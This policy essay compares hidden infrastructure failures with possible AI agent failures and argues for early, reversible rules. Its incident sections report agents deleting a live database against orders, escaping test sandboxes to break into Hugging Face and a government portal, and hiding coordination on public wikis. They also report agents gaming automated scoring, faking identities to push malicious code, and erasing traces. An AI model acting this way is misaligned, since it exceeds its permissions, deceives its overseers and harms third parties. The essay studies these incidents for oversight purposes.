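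By then three high-voltage lines had failed after touching overgrown trees, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. A neighbouring utility had telephoned at 14:32 about an earlier fault on one of the lines, but FirstEnergy's operator dismissed the report because his own system showed nothing. The regional coordinator, MISO, had software that could have warned of the danger, but an analyst had turned off its automatic schedule to fix a fault and forgotten to turn it back on before going to lunch. The software was fully working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the failures began to cascade. By 16:12 the north-eastern grid had broken into separate islands.

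Much of this could have been known beforehand. Inspectors who flew over the lines in 2001 and 2002 noted many trees that needed cutting. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before. Overgrown trees and poor operator training had contributed to earlier large outages. Investigators had recommended remedies, but NERC, the industry's reliability body, had no effective process for checking whether anyone adopted them. Even so, the task force found that at 15:05, just before the first of the three lines failed, the grid was within its prescribed electrical limits and could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible faults, so an inspector looking only at the electrical readings would have passed it.

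NERC's standards were voluntary. Its members drafted and voted on them, and NERC could not penalise a utility that ignored them. According to the task force, NERC and the industry already knew that some standards were too vague and had been slow to fix them. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) concluded that the causes had been preventable before that day. The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make the standards mandatory, as the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported. The blackout gave Congress a reason to fix a weakness that many people in the industry already recognised. It provided for mandatory standards in 2005, and the first took effect in June 2007.

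### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% for the day fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their joint report on the crash nearly five months later, on 30 September.

At 14:32 a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In the 14 seconds from 14:45:13, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. A five-second trading pause on the futures exchange halted the fall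 there, but the disruption had spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments before, including some at a penny and others at $100,000. Exchanges and regulators later agreed to cancel them.

The harm was visible at once, but establishing the cause took far longer. Investigators had to piece together records of that afternoon's orders from many exchanges and firms. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the futures market that day. The joint report had not mentioned him, and economists still disagree about how much he contributed.

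Regulators had already worried about parts of this. In January 2010 the SEC asked for public comment on the risks of high-frequency trading, and in April it proposed a system for identifying large traders. The absurd prices were also a known hazard. They were placeholder quotes, which market makers posted because they had to quote some price and never expected anyone to accept. Still, probably no single firm could have predicted the sequence, since none could see all the orders. Of the three cases, this one fits Perrow's theory best.

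Exchanges introduced automatic pauses for individual shares within weeks of the 2010 crash. In 2012 the SEC adopted a rule for a consolidated audit trail, a record that tracks every order across all the markets. Brokers began reporting to it only in 2020.

### Knight Capital in August 2012

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders in American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. An SEC order from October 2013 traces the loss to a trading function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterward.

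In late July 2012, a technician at Knight Capital installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. When the market opened on 1 August, that server began sending out orders and did not stop. Knight's system made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg there too.

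Knight Capital could have found the fault before it caused harm. The old code, called Power Peg, had been on its servers for nine years, and before the market opened its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Outsiders had little chance of finding the fault because the code was private.

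A 2010 SEC rule already required brokers with direct market access to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Knight's controls were inadequate, and the SEC fined it $12 million in the first case under the rule. The rule failed to prevent the harm because nobody had tested whether Knight's controls would stop a runaway program. In 2014 the SEC adopted stricter testing and reporting rules for exchanges and certain other market systems, but not for brokers such as Knight.

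### Prevented failures and the problem of hindsight

These cases show that warnings can exist without leading to action, but they all ended in failure. Perrow points out that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, and nobody studies the plants that had both conditions but no accident. Suppose 200 utilities have overgrown trees and unreliable alarm software, and one of them causes a blackout. These conditions look like an obvious warning afterwards, but the same warning would have applied beforehand to all 200 utilities, including the 199 that were not about to cause a blackout.

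Hindsight also affects inspectors. In August 1985, eight months after the disaster at Union Carbide's Bhopal plant, the company's plant in West Virginia had a smaller chemical leak. According to Perrow, safety inspectors had declared the West Virginia plant very safe shortly before the leak, and the same agency called it an accident waiting to happen afterwards. Perrow also reports that the US government counted 17 chemical releases over 20 years that could have been as catastrophic as Bhopal. None were, because other conditions, such as wind towards a nearby population, were missing. A plant with a dangerous fault can therefore look safe for decades. Turner cautioned against using later knowledge to judge decision-makers too harshly, and Reason accepted that his theory would fail if people could identify latent failures only in hindsight.

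Some failures do come to light in time. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department put the cost of repairs in the United States at about $100 billion, and the new year brought few serious failures. Some of the repairs may have been unnecessary, since countries that prepared less also had little trouble, although they may have benefited from software others had already fixed. But nearly everyone knew what the fault was, when it would strike and who owned the affected programs.

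From January 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 women received wrong risk estimates for Down's syndrome. The results looked ordinary, and the hospital did not find the error until late May.

Aviation developed a way to learn from failures that hurt nobody. In December 1974 a TWA jet crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for all airlines, so that they could learn from each other's near misses. Pilots lose little by reporting, because a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually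 avoids a penalty, and the regulator doesn't learn who reported it.

Flight Safety Australia's *Professor James Reason CBE, 1938–2025* reports that flying has become about ten times safer since the early 1990s, measured by fatal accidents relative to passengers flown, and attributes this to many systems and technologies. Near-miss reporting probably deserves part of the credit, though nobody can say how much. But the reports are useless if nobody acts on them. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found more than 15,000 earlier close encounters between airliners and helicopters around the airport in just over three years of records.

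Bank supervisors use stress tests to look for weaknesses before even a near miss occurs. They imagine a severe recession and calculate whether each bank would have enough capital to survive it. In 2009, the first such American test showed that ten of the nineteen largest banks needed about $75 billion more capital in total. But a test covers only the banks and dangers that supervisors include. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. It was not yet due for a stress test, and the main scenario in the 2022 test had assumed falling rates.

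Some infrastructure failures are found before they cause harm. Failures tend to stay hidden when a broken system produces normal-looking results, as with FirstEnergy's silent alarms and the Sheffield risk estimates. They also tend to stay hidden when information is divided and no one has the job of putting it together, or when people lack an incentive to report a fault because the loss is small or reporting it brings trouble. Year 2000 repairs, near-miss reports and stress tests each removed at least one of these obstacles to finding faults.

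These obstacles can combine. From 1999 the British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, whose errors made some branches appear to be short of money. The Post Office blamed the people who ran the branches, and told many of them that nobody else had reported such problems. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the High Court did not rule until 2019 that the software could have caused the shortfalls. Each person saw only their own branch's accounts, and the Post Office, which could compare them all, had a strong interest in trusting its system.

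### Do AI agents meet these conditions?

AI agents meet several of the conditions that let failures go unnoticed until they cause harm. When an agent pays too much, the payment looks ordinary. Many deployers also build on models from the same few developers, so one fault can affect users with no connection to each other. In *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, Kaffes, a computer scientist at Columbia, warns of mistakes that happen "quietly, quickly, and at scale" and take hours or days to notice. He offers this as professional judgement, without measurements, but simple arithmetic suggests that the lag could be much longer when each loss is small.

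Suppose 50,000 people use purchasing agents built on the same model, and each week a fault makes the agents overpay by $40 for 0.2% of the users. The fault affects 100 people a week, and they lose $4,000 in total, which adds up to $48,000 after twelve weeks. If the fault strikes at random, about 1,200 people have each lost $40 once, which is too little to be worth a complaint. The total would not stand out either, because if each user's agent spends an average of $1,000 a week, the overpayments are 0.008% of all spending.

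Some people complain anyway. If one in 200 does, there will be about six complaints in twelve weeks. But if ten vendors share the 50,000 users equally, each can expect fewer than one complaint, and there is roughly an 80% chance that no vendor receives three or more. A vendor that receives one or two could reasonably attribute them to customer mistakes, and the developer of the shared model might not hear of any.

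The total loss is the number of users multiplied by the share affected each week, the loss per person and the number of weeks before somebody finds the fault. Finding it after one week instead of twelve therefore reduces the loss from $48,000 to $4,000. A vendor could do this with a program that compares every payment with the supplier's quote. Checking a random sample is less efficient, because the vendor would have to check about 1,500 of the 50,000 accounts in a given week for a 95% chance of including at least one overpayment. With five million users, the twelve-week loss would be $4.8 million, and each affected person would still lose only $40 at a time.

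FirstEnergy's alarms failed silently, but the blackout was obvious to everyone and led to an investigation. The overpaying agents keep working, so no breakdown draws attention to them. The essay *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* treats individual mistakes as less of a concern, arguing that someone whose agent books the wrong flight or pays too much for eggs will be more careful next time. That is reasonable for the wrong flight, but people can learn from an overpayment only if they notice it.

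The essay gives more weight to the risk that many agents, each doing its job correctly, will together cause a disaster. In its fictional 2028 example, agents respond to an internet outage by moving their companies' work to other cloud providers, whose own agents mistake the rush for an attack and lock customers out. Power cuts and market chaos follow. The scenario resembles the flash crash and shows how tight coupling between agents might work, but because it is fiction, it isn't evidence of how likely such a cascade is.

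Nobody is also responsible for watching the purchasing agents as a whole system. The vendors see their own customers, the developer sees requests to its model and the banks see payments. Knowledge of the grid was divided too. FirstEnergy's IT staff knew about the servers, the neighbouring utility knew about a line and the operators knew about neither. But the grid at least had a regional coordinator whose job was to watch the wider system, even though its software was out of action that afternoon.

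The comparison with infrastructure fails in other respects. Users can still switch off many agents, whereas a household in Cleveland could not change grids. If the workshop's agent goes wrong, the owner can phone the varnish supplier and order as before. In Perrow's terms this is loose coupling, which keeps most failures small. A developer that finds a fault in a shared model can also correct it for all users at once, while utilities had to cut their trees line by line. Some agent failures, such as deleting a user's files, are obvious to the user soon afterwards.

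But an off switch helps only once somebody has found the fault, and it becomes less useful as people come to depend on the agent. Star and Ruhleder ask *when* something is infrastructure. The purchasing agent is a convenience in its first month. It becomes infrastructure for the workshop once the former buyer has left, nobody remembers the suppliers' terms and the varnish supplier no longer takes orders by telephone. By then, changing how the agent works will also cost more.

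If the vendor's product cannot run without one developer's model, that model is already infrastructure for the vendor, even while the workshop can manage without the agent. The case for treating agents like infrastructure is therefore strongest for the models and connections that many deployers share, and weaker for a single agent that its user can still replace with a phone call.

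## How has harm from AI agents come to light so far?

Several incidents involving AI agents in 2025 and 2026 went undiscovered for a long time, as we would expect if agents fail as quietly as FirstEnergy's alarms did. But most of the well-documented incidents happened during tests, and many were intrusions into other people's computer systems, so they are weaker evidence about agents doing everyday tasks such as buying varnish.

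### Eleven incidents

The second column lists the first people known to have noticed something wrong, even if they did not know that an AI agent had caused it.

| Incident | First noticed by | Made public | Known damage | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deletes a database, July 2025 | The user, while working with the agent | Same month, by the user | Live data lost, then recovered | Ordinary use |
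| Outage at Amazon's cloud business linked to its agent Kiro, December 2025 | Amazon, during the outage | February 2026, by the press | One service down for 13 hours in one region | Ordinary use inside Amazon |
| OpenClaw agent publishes an attack on a volunteer, February 2026 | The volunteer, within days | Same month, by the volunteer | Harm to his reputation | Ordinary use |
| Anthropic's models enter real companies' systems, from April 2026 | Anthropic, by late July | 30 July | Three organisations breached | Test |
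| Agents fill a German wiki with messages, from 24 May 2026 | The site's moderator, 2 June, as spam | 4 September, by outside researchers | Tens of hours of cleaning up | Developer's training or test |
| Agents try to break into three public data sites, 25 May to 21 June 2026 | Outside researchers, by September | 23 September | Attempts only | Probably a developer's training or test |
| Agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, in August | 24 September, by the government | Some non-public files read | Developer's test |
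| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, about 11 July | 16 July; cause on 21 July | Passwords, internal data and private code taken | Developer's test |
| Agents target real people during a British government test, 25–28 July 2026 | The testers, by early August | 4 August | None known | Government test |
| Data breach reported to Spain's regulator, 2026 | Unknown | By 16 September | Personal data reached, allegedly | Apparent attack |
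| Agents probe Epoch AI's website, October 2026 | Unknown | By Epoch AI | No private data reached | Outside evaluator's test |

### Failures in ordinary use

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. He found the damage himself and complained on social media. The victim also noticed the harm in a case involving OpenClaw, free software for running a personal AI agent. After a volunteer at Matplotlib, a charting library, rejected code that an OpenClaw agent had submitted, the agent published an article attacking him. He read it and wrote his own account within days, but did not know who had set the agent running.

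The Amazon case took about two months to become public. In February 2026, citing people inside the company, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro make the changes that caused December's outage. Amazon blamed an employee whose access permissions were too broad, and argued the same thing could have happened with any tool. Both accounts can be true. Customers could see that a service was down, but only Amazon could know that an agent was involved.

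A missing database, an insulting article and a stopped service are all hard to overlook. None of them resembles a purchasing agent overpaying by $40. Less obvious failures like that may be missing from these cases because they go unnoticed or because they are rare. Complaints can't show which, so somebody would have to check a random sample of agents' payments, including those made for satisfied users.

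### Hugging Face and three earlier warnings

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing two models on a set of hacking problems and had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents were not supposed to have unrestricted access to the internet.

OpenAI's technical report records three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to a hacking test. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal server, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server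 offline, cancelled the agents' passwords, told the software's maker about the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (2026) reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not know either. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the next day, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were responsible. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

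Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring. Hugging Face told The Record that it had found no tampering with the public models and data on its site. Such tampering could have spread the damage to many other companies.

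An even earlier sign emerged in September. The independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site on 13 May, 59 days before the attack. He told Reuters that catching this in May could have prevented the later breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI had already disclosed part of the May activity.

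The alert on 27 June may look clearer in hindsight than it did then, because an outsider can't tell how many similar alerts led to nothing. The response to the discovery on 5 July is harder to excuse, because staff had found a serious compromise of their own server. OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders of its incident response did not grasp what the agents' messages to each other meant. This is the kind of scattered information that Turner described. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

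### The German wiki and the Medicare portal

During May and June, other agents, apparently also OpenAI's, left messages on DSEWiki, a nearly abandoned German site for programmers. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by a group of outside researchers, describes about 18,000 posts. The agents had timed web-research tasks and used the site to share answers, although OpenAI had meant them only to read the internet. The researchers attribute the posts to OpenAI because of the names and network addresses the agents used.

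The site's moderator noticed spam on 2 June, nine days after the first posts, according to the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). The moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time. *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* (Business Today, 2026) reported that, at the peak, the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The person harmed therefore knew about the harm early, but saw it as a spam problem.

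Visitors from network addresses registered to OpenAI began viewing the pages on 21 June, and agent activity nearly stopped the next day. If those visitors were staff who understood what they saw, somebody at OpenAI knew 75 days before the public did. The outside researchers found the wiki only in late August, while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two people who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI answered that the wiki activity was unrelated to that breach and did not belong in a report on it.

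The Medicare case, by contrast, came to light through a wider review by OpenAI of its agents' behaviour. On 18 June an agent doing an internal research task for OpenAI asked an Australian government website for health statistics. The site repeatedly refused, and the agent found a way around the refusal. OpenAI discovered this in August and on 10 September e-mailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the site. Staff there read the e-mail the next day, checked that it was genuine and reported it to the national cyber security centre on 15 September. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) gives this chronology.

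The files were not very sensitive, and the government has since published them. Investigators have found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records, but they are still checking whether it also wrote files to an internal server. Australia's acting prime minister called it a very serious incident with a relatively minor impact. The delay bothered the government at least as much as the damage, and the prime minister raised it with OpenAI's chief executive by phone.

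### Other tests that reached outsiders

Other organisations besides OpenAI also lost track of tests. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations in badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios reported that Meta had also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during tests. Some of the causes were mundane. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* (2026) that it invented a company name for a simulated target and later discovered that a real website had the same name. In a handful of runs, models tried to get into the real website.

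Britain's government-run AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its test from 25 to 28 July, beginning four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. Across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to AISI's technical paper as quoted by Willison (2026). *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026) reports that these actions came from ten of the attempts, about 8%. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and tried unsuccessfully to persuade the reviewers of a public software project to accept malicious code.

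AISI first warned GitHub, which hosted the project, then published its account a week after the test ended. Anthropic, whose model was used in most of the runs, stressed that AISI had removed safeguards and set no specific limits on internet use. AISI asks for caution in interpreting the incident, partly because of how it designed the test.

The two latest cases in the table are less well documented. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an agent that allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. This appears to have been an attack, in which case the agent did what its user wanted. In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI reports that agents probed its website three times in October, during another company's test of AI behaviour. The agents also impersonated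 Epoch AI's staff.

### How long discovery took

Six of the test cases have dates good enough to calculate a detection lag or at least put limits on it. All figures are in days from the start of the incident. "Cause" here means that AI agents were responsible.

| Incident | Until someone noticed | Until someone knew the cause | Until the public knew the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | about 0 | 9 | 10 |
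| AISI's test | 10 at most | 10 at most | 10 |
| Anthropic's tests | 120 at most | 120 at most | 91 to 120 |
| Medicare portal | 44 to 74 | 44 to 74 | 98 |
| German wiki | 9 | probably 28 | 103 |
| Public data sites | 121 at most | 121 at most | 121 |

In these six cases, the public learned the cause a median of about 14 weeks after the event (last column). Because there are only six cases and they weren't chosen at random, the median can't be used to predict how long the next one will take.

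Victims noticed something was wrong long before anyone outside the developer knew the cause. Hugging Face saw an intruder and the wiki's moderator saw spam, but neither could tell whose software was responsible. Hugging Face's announcement may well have led OpenAI to make its own sooner, since it gave OpenAI's staff a known break-in to compare with their records. There was no similar public warning about the Medicare portal or the wiki.

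The public got an explanation fastest in two cases, one where the victim had already announced the break-in and one where a government body had run the test. In the Medicare case, apparently only the developer, OpenAI, knew about the incident, and it told the government 10 to 40 days after discovering it. OpenAI says it used that time to check what the agent had reached. The government then took another 14 days to tell the public.

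Outsiders found the attempts on the three data sites by reading the public records of a web security service. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traced agents' use of that service back to at least 6 March, more than six months before the paper was published. A week later, the same group's *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026) reported two more hacking attempts, both crude and unsuccessful, on government sites. The group found no sign in the service's records that agents had obtained anything non-public. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them.

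### What the table cannot include

The lags above are probably shorter than those for agents in general, because a table of incidents can include only failures that someone has discovered.

The number of undiscovered cases is hard to estimate. After the German wiki became public, six sets of investigators looked for other sites that agents had used in the same way, and all of those who spoke to Reuters had found more than ten. One counted 18, according to The Standard's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (2026). Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two catches, and the same method could work here. If, hypothetically, another investigator had found 12 sites and nine of them were among those 18, the estimated total would be 18 × 12 ÷ 9, or 24. But the method assumes that the searches are independent. Many of these investigators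 started from the same messages on the same wiki, so they would tend to find the same sites, and the estimate would be too low.

Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* (2026) reports that the forensics firm Asymmetric Security found that OpenAI's agents had collected data from 55 websites and that some of the traces had been erased or put out of reach. The firm could not tell whether the agents were hiding their activity or whether the rules of a test had led to the same result. OpenAI said that most of the activity was routine research.

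Companies also know of incidents that they have not individually described in public. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face incident, METR published a report based partly on confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR counted 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, for example by inventing results or leaving a test environment.

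Tests are over-represented among known incidents because developers record them closely and often switch off safeguards that customers would have. OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but it is a fair objection to treating the July attack as typical of what customers' agents do. OpenAI is also over-represented, partly because researchers who had learned to recognise its agents went looking for more of them. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* (2026) has since added reports on models from other developers, including MiniMax and xAI's Grok, which tried to get around restrictions on an American government website during test runs. That report, written by volunteers, did not establish that any attempt succeeded.

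### What developers publish beforehand

Buyers and regulators could rely less on incidents if developers published how they test their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined how much developers do publish. It covered 30 agents, selected from 95 candidates found using AI models. Each agent had to work with little supervision, pursue broad goals over several steps, change things outside itself and cope with loosely worded instructions. It also had to matter, for instance because many people searched for it or because its developer was worth at least $1 billion, and be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming. Twelve were chat products, five worked in a web browser and thirteen automated tasks for businesses.

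Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, 1,350 in all. Seven of them compiled the entries, each covering the topics they knew best for every agent, and a second person checked each entry. They used only public material and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. About a quarter replied, and four sent substantive comments.

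Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, making 240 entries across the 30 agents, and the team found no public information for 135 of them (56%). For 25 agents, the developer had disclosed no results from its own safety tests. The team found no information about outside testing for 23 agents and could document it for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Four agents had a published safety document about the agent itself rather than just its underlying model, and nine had published capability scores.

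These figures don't prove that the other companies did no testing. The index uses "none found" when the team found no public information, and "none" when it could confirm that something did not exist. An outside firm tested the security of HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, but HubSpot published neither the methods nor the results. A company might keep results private to avoid helping attackers, or publish them in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two the team covered. The team also left out tests of the underlying model. Still, a test whose results nobody can see doesn't help the owner of a furniture workshop choose between two purchasing agents.

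Disclosure does not prove safety either. OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about safety than most other developers in the index, but their models were involved in most of the incidents above. The index covers only products on public sale as of the end of 2025, whereas the Hugging Face attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Staufer and colleagues point out that systems inside the AI companies are much more opaque than the ones they indexed.

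Two other findings bear on how soon anyone would notice a failure. Twelve of the 30 agents offered users no activity monitoring, or only a notice when they reached a usage limit. Only seven had stable, published technical details that websites could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves as ordinary browsers. A moderator would have as much trouble identifying one of those six as the German moderator had with OpenAI's agents.

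### Warnings in time, or problems already fixed?

People who oppose new rules can find support in these incidents. Hugging Face itself stopped the attack. Volunteers found much of what OpenAI had missed or kept quiet. OpenAI briefly paused some of its training to add safeguards, promised closer monitoring and published a long account of its own mistakes. The known damage was mostly limited to some stolen code and credentials, a lost database and evenings of a moderator's time. Companies also run tests to find dangerous behaviour before customers do, and a rule that punished every bad result might lead them to test less.

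Supporters of early rules take the opposite view, that these were near misses that came in time to prepare for something worse. They can point out that the tests harmed people who had never agreed to take part. Luck also played a large part in the discoveries. Outsiders could reconstruct what the agents had done because the wiki kept old versions of its pages and the security service published its records, but a purchasing agent's payments leave no such public trail.

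Organisations have been better at finding problems than at fixing them. OpenAI closed one route out of its test environment in early July, and agents found another within days. AISI's incident came after the industry had heard about the Hugging Face incident, and Epoch AI's came in October, after several more disclosures. Different organisations ran those tests, so a fix at one did not protect outsiders from tests run by another. This supports sharing what went wrong and telling victims quickly. It is much weaker support for restricting ordinary products, because hardly any of the evidence concerns them.

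### Who should investigate

In late July, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived anyone, and then to trace the behaviour to the training that produced it. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR accepts that this could take months, and suggests shorter first reports so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

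OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, assess the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. The investigators received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the models' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

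The investigation also changed the early explanation, which was that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly, and had broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could pass those answers off as legitimate. A company that believed the early explanation might have focused on hiding the answers better, leaving the incentive to deceive the scoring program in place.

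Redwood Research considers the access it received an excellent precedent. But OpenAI decided what the investigators would examine, and Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. Four people told Reuters that some people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the inquiry into agents' activity. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation. That week included the attack but began after the warnings of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, so the outside investigation did not examine why OpenAI's staff had let the tests continue.

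## Why not wait until the harms are clear?

The argument for governing AI agents early has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms from AI agents stay hidden at first.
2. Agents become more expensive to control as their use spreads.
3. Some early measures are cheap or easy to reverse.
4. Those measures should therefore not wait for proof of harm.

The conclusion supports a duty to log an agent's payments, but not a ban on purchasing agents, because a ban would burden every firm that wants to use them. It also depends on the rarely stated assumption that measures that are easy to adopt do some good. Knight Capital's 97 warning e-mails were easy to send, but staff did not read them.

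The first premise has the most evidence. The public did not learn what caused several incidents in 2026 until at least three months later, and a $40 overpayment would be harder to notice than a break-in.

Critics of early rules accept part of this premise. The best-known critique is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They note that when a car fails, investigators can usually trace the accident to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about what harm social media does, so the companies felt less pressure and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. For example, the harm is easier to trace when an agent deletes a database than when it quietly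 overpays.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The second premise is half of a well-known problem in technology policy, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't predict its effects well enough to know what to change. Once the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

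In the purchasing agent's first month, the bookkeeping vendor could require it to phone the supplier to confirm every change of bank details. Five years later, 50,000 firms might use the agent, many suppliers might have closed their telephone order lines, and other companies' agents might exchange orders in a format that doesn't allow for a confirmation step. Adding the step would then require thousands of firms to change their systems together.

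Some choices cannot be undone. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a University of Toronto research demonstration from June 2026 in which publicly available models powered a worm, a program that copies itself from device to device, that adapted its strategy as it spread. No company could withdraw those models from everyone who has a copy.

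Other parts of an agent remain easy to change. A vendor can lower a payment limit for all its customers overnight, no matter how many it has. The second premise is therefore strongest for published models, shared formats and lost skills, and weakest for settings that one company controls.

The Collingridge dilemma gives no general support to early bans, although people sometimes cite it in their favour. A regulator who bans a product in its first year knows as little about its effects as the company selling it. The ban can also become entrenched, because firms organise around it and some come to profit from it. Collingridge advised favouring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. A logging duty that expires after three years and a payment limit that a regulator can raise both meet that standard.

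Rules that can legally be reversed may still be hard to remove. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments expand during crises and never fully shrink back. This is a serious objection to the third premise. An expiry date partly answers it, because the rule then ends unless legislators vote to keep it. But Higgs's argument also counts against waiting, since it concerns powers that governments take in a crisis. A parliament that first considers AI agents in the week after a disaster is likely to pass something broad and keep it.

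### A worked example

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how the premises fit together. Suppose a hidden fault in purchasing agents would cost $100 million if nobody did anything about it, and let *p* be the probability that this harm occurs.

Early safeguards cost 10 whether or not the harm occurs, and they halve the loss from 100 to 50 if it does. If *p* is the probability of the harm, the expected cost of acting early is 10 + 50*p*. Waiting costs nothing if the harm never occurs. If it does occur, people discover it late and still lose 80, and the repair costs another 25 because thousands of firms already depend on the agents. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 105*p*. Acting early has the lower expected cost when *p* exceeds 10/55, or about 18%.

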